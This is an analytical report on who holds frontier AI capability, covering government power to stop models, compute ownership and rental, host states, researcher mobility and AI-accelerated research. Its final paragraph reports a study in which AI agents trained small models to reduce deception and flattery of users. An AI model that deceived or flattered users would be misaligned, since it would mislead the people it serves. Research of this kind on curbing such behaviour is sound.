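# Where frontier AI capability resides: firms, states or both

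## What it means to hold a frontier AI capability

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few firms, almost all American or Chinese, produce them. Governments have begun to treat these models as strategic goods and argue over who should set the rules for them.

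The argument over where frontier AI capability resides often depends on who "has" it, and "has" can mean different things. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Anthropic had trained the models, but a letter from the department was enough to switch them off.

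### From chips to a usable model

Training a frontier model requires an enormous number of calculations done in parallel, and the chips that do this well, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), are specialised and expensive. The computing power they supply is known as "compute". Large numbers of these chips need a data centre with heavy cooling and a large grid connection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026, and estimates that it costs three to five billion dollars and needs a power supply of roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent from a specialist provider or from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns very large ones.

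Researchers are the other big expense. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures that put researchers at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model, and hardware at half to two-thirds. Researchers choose the data, design the model and work out what to change when a training run gives poor results. A newcomer also needs the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, "which money alone does not buy".

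The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how a model is trained. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The model consists of layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, or weight. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later attempts. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers show the base model examples of the work they want, reward good answers, penalise bad ones and test between rounds. This stage takes less compute but much more labour.

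Training an AI model produces a file of weights containing billions of numbers, or trillions for the largest models. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the people, data or machines that produced it.

The developer then decides who else, if anyone, may use the model. Some companies let only their own staff use a model. Usually the file stays on servers that the developer owns or rents. Customers type questions into a website or have their software send them through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate, and the servers send back answers. The customers never receive the weights. The developer can instead publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it announced in July 2026.

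### Five powers

Someone who says that a firm or a country "has" frontier AI may mean that it holds any of five powers. Each can be illustrated with a bus service.

| Power | What its holder can do | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Produce the next frontier model | A factory designs and makes next year's bus. |
| Run | Operate an existing model on chips it can count on | A bus company with a vehicle, a driver and fuel carries passengers, though it could never make a bus. |
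| Stop | Prevent a model's training, release or use | A licensing office takes the bus off the road. |
| Compel | Have the model used or altered against the builder's wishes | A government orders the bus company to evacuate a flooded town. |
| Replace | Carry on with something good enough when a supplier withdraws the model | A town that loses its bus service puts on a train. |

Building is the hardest power to acquire because it requires all the necessary inputs at once, and requires them again every year. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to modelling by the research group Epoch AI that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the compute needed for any fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build a model as good as last year's best, but newer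 models will always have surpassed it. Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, does not solve this problem because somebody has to build the stronger model first. The term "builder" is therefore best kept for an organisation that can produce the next frontier model, regardless of what it has produced before.

Running a model costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a state tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to equip itself to run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive government work. A ministry that instead subscribes to an American company's API cannot run the model itself, however heavily it relies on the answers.

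Stopping a model requires no skill in AI, but it does require control over the computers running it. A government can order a company to shut off its servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, because copies sit on machines that nobody has listed. Developers also lose control of a model when they release its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that they cannot revise their training choices after release and can do little to trace the versions that spread.

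It is harder for a government to compel a developer to build something than to stop it, because building requires people to do the work. In practice, a state that can stop a product can also bargain for changes to it. When foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, the model had tighter guardrails than before.

The power to replace a model matters most to those who depend on someone else's, and satellite navigation shows how much they may pay for that power. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the mere possibility of losing access led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou.

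How good a replacement has to be depends on the job. A country cut off from American models in the summer of 2026 might have turned to Kimi K3. British and American government evaluators tested it on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would not have had access to those models' full capability. A model of Kimi K3's standard may be good enough for sorting security logs or reviewing code.

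A single actor seldom has all five powers. Anthropic can build and run frontier models, but in June it could not keep offering two of them. The United States government could stop it from offering them, although the government had built neither. A state in that position is a coercive controller, meaning that it can stop a builder or compel it to act, whether or not the state could build a model itself.

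That definition allows governments other than the builder's own to fill the role. Even the United States and China rely on foreign suppliers for advanced lithography, the technique of printing circuits onto chips, and on factories in Taiwan. Each of these is a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever governs it can cut others off. A state that governs a chokepoint may have some power to stop future models but none over a model already in use. Woodward and Rogoyski divide states more coarsely into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which means everyone else to varying degrees. This shorthand is convenient, but it treats a firm and its government as a single holder, although the two were on opposite sides in June 2026.

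### Ownership, possession and control

A further difficulty is that different parties can own, possess and control the same asset, anywhere in the chain from chips to weights. Legal ownership is a right that a court will enforce. Physical possession means having the thing itself, such as the chips in a building or the file on a disk. Effective control is the ability to decide what the thing does and have that decision carried out. A rental firm owns a hired car, while the driver possesses it and controls where it goes, though the police can override the driver's choice by closing the road.

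Rented compute works in much the same way. The provider owns and houses the chips, while the developer decides what to run on them. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its compute. Neither Amazon's financial stake nor its possession of machines Anthropic depends on would, by itself, let Amazon decide how Anthropic trains Claude.

The June order changed what Anthropic could do with the weights, but not who owned them or where they were stored. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier and not on the platforms. By contrast, a developer that publishes its weights can keep its rights in the model and attach a licence, but anyone who downloads the weights controls a copy.

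Having data centres on national soil can similarly be mistaken for controlling them. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites studies of compute infrastructure in which the location of data, or a policy on paper, overstated a country's actual control, which depended on who owned the equipment, who supplied it and where it physically sat. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) focuses on operational control, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, has agreed a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt AI campus. The campus is on Emirati soil, but its chips are American, and the UAE had to accept US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China as part of the arrangement.

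*Sovereign AI* (2025) concludes from such cases that sovereignty over AI is a continuum, and that its degree can differ across data, compute, models and norms. That seems right as a description, but it is awkward for anyone drawing up a membership list, because a state or firm is either on the list or off it.

### Who would get a seat

Who counts as a holder of frontier AI capability matters because most of the people who write rules for frontier AI do not make it. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the most notable AI models of 2024 and says that "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes". One remedy is to give "capability holders" seats in international rule-setting.

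Few international AI governance bodies now select members by capability. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen such bodies and agreements by how they admit members, and classed only the OECD's AI principles as "capability-gated". The others select by shared values or region, operate as clubs, or admit any state that wants to join. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is open to all 193 member states. WAICO, which China proposed, is also designed to be open to all of them, and 29 countries had signed up by August, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

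Proposals that do select members by capability choose different ones, depending on which kind of power counts as capability. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, suggested a core group for the summits on advanced AI that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Their possible entry criteria include "national AI capabilities" and "jurisdiction over entities developing state-of-the-art AI", along with expert talent and regulation. A state could qualify through its own capabilities or through its authority over a company. The memo names the European Union and fifteen countries as candidates, including the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain. It would add the leading AI companies, perhaps as observers.

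If holding a frontier AI capability meant building the models, few states could qualify. The fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from the United States and China, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no other state is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. Taken literally, the test would exclude the United States and China too, since companies, not governments, build the models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that small groups of "frontier AI states" might deal with urgent risks first. That term could mean states that build the models or states that only host the companies building them.

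Coercive power is more central to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The treaty's Executive Council would begin with the United States and China and might later add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Only states are eligible, so Anthropic could not join, but a country with no notable AI company could qualify if it had jurisdiction over a chokepoint in the chip supply.

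*The AI power paradox* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection AI, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, puts companies first. It proposes including technology firms in international summits and making them signatories to AI agreements, though without the rights of states. Someone would still have to decide which firms qualify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks applicants in its *Membership* criteria to prove that they can "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, so a company that deploys such models without developing them could qualify. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* page also counts as "frontier" any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum chose that definition to admit more companies than the current leaders.

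In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at Évian. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) described the lunch as "the sovereigns of geography sitting alongside the sovereigns of intelligence". By mid-July three of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role.

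Builders have also differed over which states should join them. At Évian, Amodei told the leaders that their cooperation should exclude China, according to a CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had backed a US-led governance body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. China is one of Woodward and Rogoyski's two producer states, and it imposes export controls of its own. It would therefore be hard to exclude China with a test of capability alone, whether the test was based on having builders on a state's territory or on the state's power over them. Excluding China would take an additional test, such as shared values or alliance with the United States.

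## Who owns, rents and hosts the computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that trains and runs their models. They rent it, mostly from larger companies, some of which sell competing models. Owning chips, renting them, using them, and governing the territory where they are located therefore need to be considered separately.

Different parties own, rent and host the computing power at a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Under plans that Epoch AI recorded in 2025, Oracle would lease the cluster to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Texas and the United States govern the land it sits on. SpaceX, by contrast, trains its own Grok models in Memphis on chips it owns.

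### The owners

Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they have, so the best public figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle). Their combined share had risen from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent.

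Epoch AI roughly estimates the number of chips sold from chip makers' revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates, Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers, and the buyers' capital spending. For example, analysts estimated that Microsoft supplied about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up 88 per cent of that revenue, so Epoch AI attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft. It counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs, and Huawei's as Chinese.

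To compare fleets of different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is approximate because chips do not always reach their theoretical speed and some suit particular jobs better than others. Epoch AI runs its model many times with varying inputs and reports the median and an interval containing 90 per cent of the results. For Google's own TPU chips, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the interval is 3.1 to 4.5 million.

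Epoch AI counts a company as owning chips if it seems to control them, even where outside investors own part of the data centre or the company has pledged it as collateral for a loan. Rented chips count as the cloud company's. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, so Chinese developers can use more than 5 per cent. It covers companies based in China, not the Chinese government.

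### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
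| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

Epoch AI believes that no other developer had more compute than these five, but it has so far modelled only American developers (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

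Some of these numbers are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from that capacity by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

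Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. Multiplying that by roughly 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt gives the 1.19 million in the table. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute as OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with having three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

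The DeepMind figure involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that about 69 per cent of the chips Google owned were in operation, equivalent to some 3.4 million H100s. Google has said that about half its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for corporate customers. The other half supports DeepMind, search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 46 per cent, with a plausible range of a third to two-thirds. Google owns far more AI compute than anyone else, but DeepMind may have had less available than OpenAI, which owns almost none.

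If Google's estimated 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's compute, the total is 20 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million is then about 9 per cent of the total. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.13 million, or about 31 per cent.

Both percentages are probably too low, because the 20 million total includes all chips sold, while the table covers only chips in use. New chips can sit uninstalled for weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. With a total of 16 million, OpenAI's share rises to 11 per cent and the five developers' combined share to 38 per cent. With 12 million, the shares are 15 and 51 per cent. Epoch AI tentatively puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15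 per cent and the combined share at probably under half.

The rest of the world's AI compute goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, systems that choose advertisements and videos, and other uses. That share may shrink quickly. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the total between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years.

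### Landlords and tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly half of the compute in the table, and cloud companies own virtually all of what they use. The terms of these rentals are usually private, but Anthropic had to publish some of its own before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus commits it to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, but payments begin only as the cloud companies deliver it.

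Reported totals for all of Anthropic's commitments are larger, and they vary with what reporters include. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's customers, meanwhile, can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

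A compute supplier can harm an AI developer without breaking a contract. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". They may also learn enough about its operations to inform their own strategies. The first danger seems more serious because a frontier developer needs far more compute each year, and a supplier that honours every existing agreement can still decline to sign the next one. Other suppliers might not have much compute to spare. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

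A company that rents out computing power may also have the right to end the agreement. Under contracts signed in May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can terminate on 90 days' notice (SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). The deal covered all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, a quarter of what Anthropic was using five months earlier. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through Grok, could therefore take back a large block of its rival's compute within three months. Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX up to October, which may have different notice periods.

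But SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year, and other companies that rent out computing power also have reasons to keep their customers. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. If Trainium2 chips accounted for half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, Anthropic was using about 58 per cent of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had deployed. Amazon would struggle to find another customer for so many chips at short notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic, so they would lose money if it failed.

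AI firms that rent computing power protect themselves by using several suppliers. OpenAI, which already rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct to reduce its reliance on competitors. Outside partners will find the land and electricity and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will still be renting, but from companies with less reason to want the chips for themselves. Forlini also lists Google and Amazon among the companies that may finance Anthropic's infrastructure, with $20 billion and $15 billion respectively.

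In some cases the company that owns the computers runs its customer's model itself. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, on machines that OpenAI does not control and cannot switch to research. Epoch AI thinks counting these machines could increase OpenAI's compute total by as much as about 25 per cent, but leaves them out of the table. OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from these sales since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

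### Public computers

Governments once owned a much larger share of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers built or planned between 2019 and 2025. Companies owned about 40 per cent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. Public-sector capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity as of March 2025, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

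Isambard-AI, Britain's public AI supercomputer in Bristol, draws roughly 5 megawatts. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, 380 times as much. A machine of Isambard-AI's size can run open-weight models and train smaller ones, but is far too small to train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Other public projects are smaller. Adastra2, an addition to a French national supercomputer, cost €25 million and has 112 AMD accelerators.

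*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, indexes 185 government-backed projects as of June 2026, and 59 per cent of them involve infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, though a project can depend on foreign suppliers without naming them.

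Computing power that a government backs may also belong to a company. Nvidia attributed around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025 to "sovereign AI", its term for investments that governments outside the United States support or facilitate. Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of these investments. South Korea's government helped fund A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, but the telecoms company SK Telecom bought the GPUs that trained it.

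### The state where the chips stand

A state can act against both the owner and the tenant of a data centre on its territory. It decides on building permits and grid connections, and its police and courts have authority over the site. A rental contract gives the tenant little protection when the state intervenes, and the tenant's customers may have none. When the June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, businesses and government users in allied countries had neither warning nor any contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. SpaceX, by contrast, would have to give Anthropic 90 days' notice to reclaim its chips. The US government acted through its authority over Anthropic and did not need access to the servers.

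The United States usually has authority over the site as well as the companies, because most of the largest data centres are on its soil. In Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the computing power and China 15 per cent. CNAS adds these together to say that the two countries have 90 per cent of the compute for frontier AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski repeat the figure as the share that the two countries "control". But the dataset records where machines are, and people elsewhere can use many of them over the internet. China's 15 per cent is also not directly comparable with the 5 per cent that Chinese companies own, because the first is a share of a partial sample from early 2025 and the second is a share of the leading AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of that year. The ownership estimates do not track location, so the hyperscalers' 70 per cent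 includes data centres they have built abroad.

When a company operates abroad, its home government and the host government can be at odds. In Abu Dhabi, Oracle operates a cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for the emirate's Department of Government Enablement. CNAS puts the budget at $3.54 billion. One purpose is to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, but an American company runs the service on American chips.

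Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and several American companies would help operate it. The campus would include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, equal to more than half the capacity OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's rough guess in 2025 was that the full gigawatt would be ready in 2029. The Saudi company Humain planned up to 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia, beginning with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Humain would own the data centres but would still need American export licences for the chips.

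If the Emirati government cut power to the Abu Dhabi campus, OpenAI would lose that capacity but could keep operating elsewhere. If the Emirati government seized the chips, it could run open-weight models on them. It would get OpenAI's own models only if the weights were stored there in a form it could read, and it would still depend on American suppliers for newer chips. The US government could refuse licences for those chips or order the American operators to leave, but it would have no direct authority over G42's buildings or their power supply.

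## Who employs the researchers

A government that took over a data centre and the weights stored there could run a frontier model, but it would need researchers to build the next one. Companies employ most of the people who can do that, and those people can resign.

### What the staff know

Someone who obtains a model's weights cannot tell from them how the developer trained the model, including which data it threw out and which promising ideas failed once the model got bigger. Much of this knowledge is in researchers' heads, and no single person has all of it. An engineer who knows why a training run became unstable may know little about how the company collects its data.

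Published research fills fewer of these gaps than it once did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest models.

Anthropic guards even rough measurements of its progress. In autumn 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About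 Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic evidently thinks a competitor could gain from learning what is holding back its research, even without weights or code. The company was also two weeks from selling shares to the public, which gives a company other reasons for caution.

All this makes a laboratory hard to seize. A state could take the offices, chips and weights in a day, but the staff could then leave, taking their know-how with them. The weights and written records would stay valuable for some months, but less so as competitors released newer models. A rival can obtain know-how more easily by hiring the staff. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and every researcher who joins one brings some know-how.

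### Where researchers work and where they move

Counts of frontier researchers by employer are hard to find. Stanford HAI counts AI authors and inventors by country but does not say who employs them. Its nearest substitute is a count of notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 in 2025, universities produced one, and companies and universities jointly produced five. None of the twenty organisations on its 2025 list is a government agency. These figures probably overstate the companies' share of researchers, because a university that cannot afford a large training run can still employ many AI specialists.

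The figures by country come from Zeki, a data firm that identifies people by their visible output, such as papers, data repositories and models.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Implied net migration over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 |
| India | 50,460 | −203 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 |
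| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 |

Stanford HAI's summary is much more dramatic, reporting that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. But the only migration series in the chapter is net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow can fall sharply even if arrivals hold steady. If 1,500 researchers arrive in a year and 1,000 leave, the country gains 500. If 1,500 arrive the next year and 1,400 leave, the gain is 100, a fall of 80 per cent.

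Stanford HAI gives net flow into the United States as a 12-month rolling average, which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The values on the chart are almost all exact twelfths, so they are probably averages of monthly counts. Multiplying them by twelve gives the right-hand column of the table and puts the peak at about 3,900 people a year. On that reading, the United States was still gaining more researchers than any other country in the data, but the gain was tiny compared with the 220,520 already there.

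Neither version of the statistic is good evidence about frontier laboratories. The data exclude talent in China, so they cannot be used to compare the two countries that build frontier models. They also cover far more people than those who train such models, so a few dozen departures from key teams could matter more than the whole fall since 2022. The data may also miss some of the people who train these models, because their employers publish so little.

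### Government testers

Governments employ far fewer of these specialists, mostly to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work in the United States. The leading AI companies each employ thousands of people, though many are not researchers.

A small team can still do useful work quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski record that the two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model. Their tests included 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code in web browsers. This work takes expertise, but a team that can measure what a model does may not know how to train one.

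Outside testers also depend on what the company lets them see. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, which is not a government body, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. A government institute that relied on a company's consent would be in the same position.

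### What states can do about people

Woodward and Rogoyski list control over where talented people work as a form of sovereignty that most states cannot achieve. States still have several ways to keep researchers out of a country or a laboratory, or to stop them from leaving.

Visas are the most ordinary of these. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, a visa that American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee came too late in the year to explain much of the fall in Stanford HAI's 2025 figure.

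A state can also require researchers to have security clearances, which allow people to see classified material. The United States grants them almost exclusively to citizens, so if it classified frontier research, noncitizen researchers would lose access unless the government made exceptions.

The best-known American use of this power went badly. In 1950 the government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, and then kept him from leaving the country for five years. Qian went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. China now restricts foreign travel by some of its AI specialists.

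Export law lets the US government restrict what foreign employees can access without classifying anything. Under the deemed-export rule, Rozenshtein explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so a company may need a licence to let a foreign engineer see its model. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which probably relied on this rule, covered the company's foreign employees as well as its customers. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the faults that worry the government, and in the long run make it very hard for American companies to recruit abroad. Foreign customers regained access to Fable within three weeks, so the episode was too short to test that prediction.

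### When models do the research

These levers will matter less if AI can do the researchers' work. Whoever held the model weights and enough chips could then do research without depending on people who might resign or emigrate. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had begun to do this work but could not yet do all of it.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with an index that combines scores on a range of benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may not have been as fast.

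METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The models were speeding up Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for final training runs, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

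progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress. To double the rate with labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. Once Tadepalli counts the likely growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. One could argue that AI also deserves some credit for the extra compute if it was the reason for buying it. The dispute still matters to governments because a state that controls the chip supply can slow this kind of progress even when labour is nearly free.

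Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI research plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

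*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI and human researchers more directly. Teams of five Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery of the user, in small open-weight models. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The human ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

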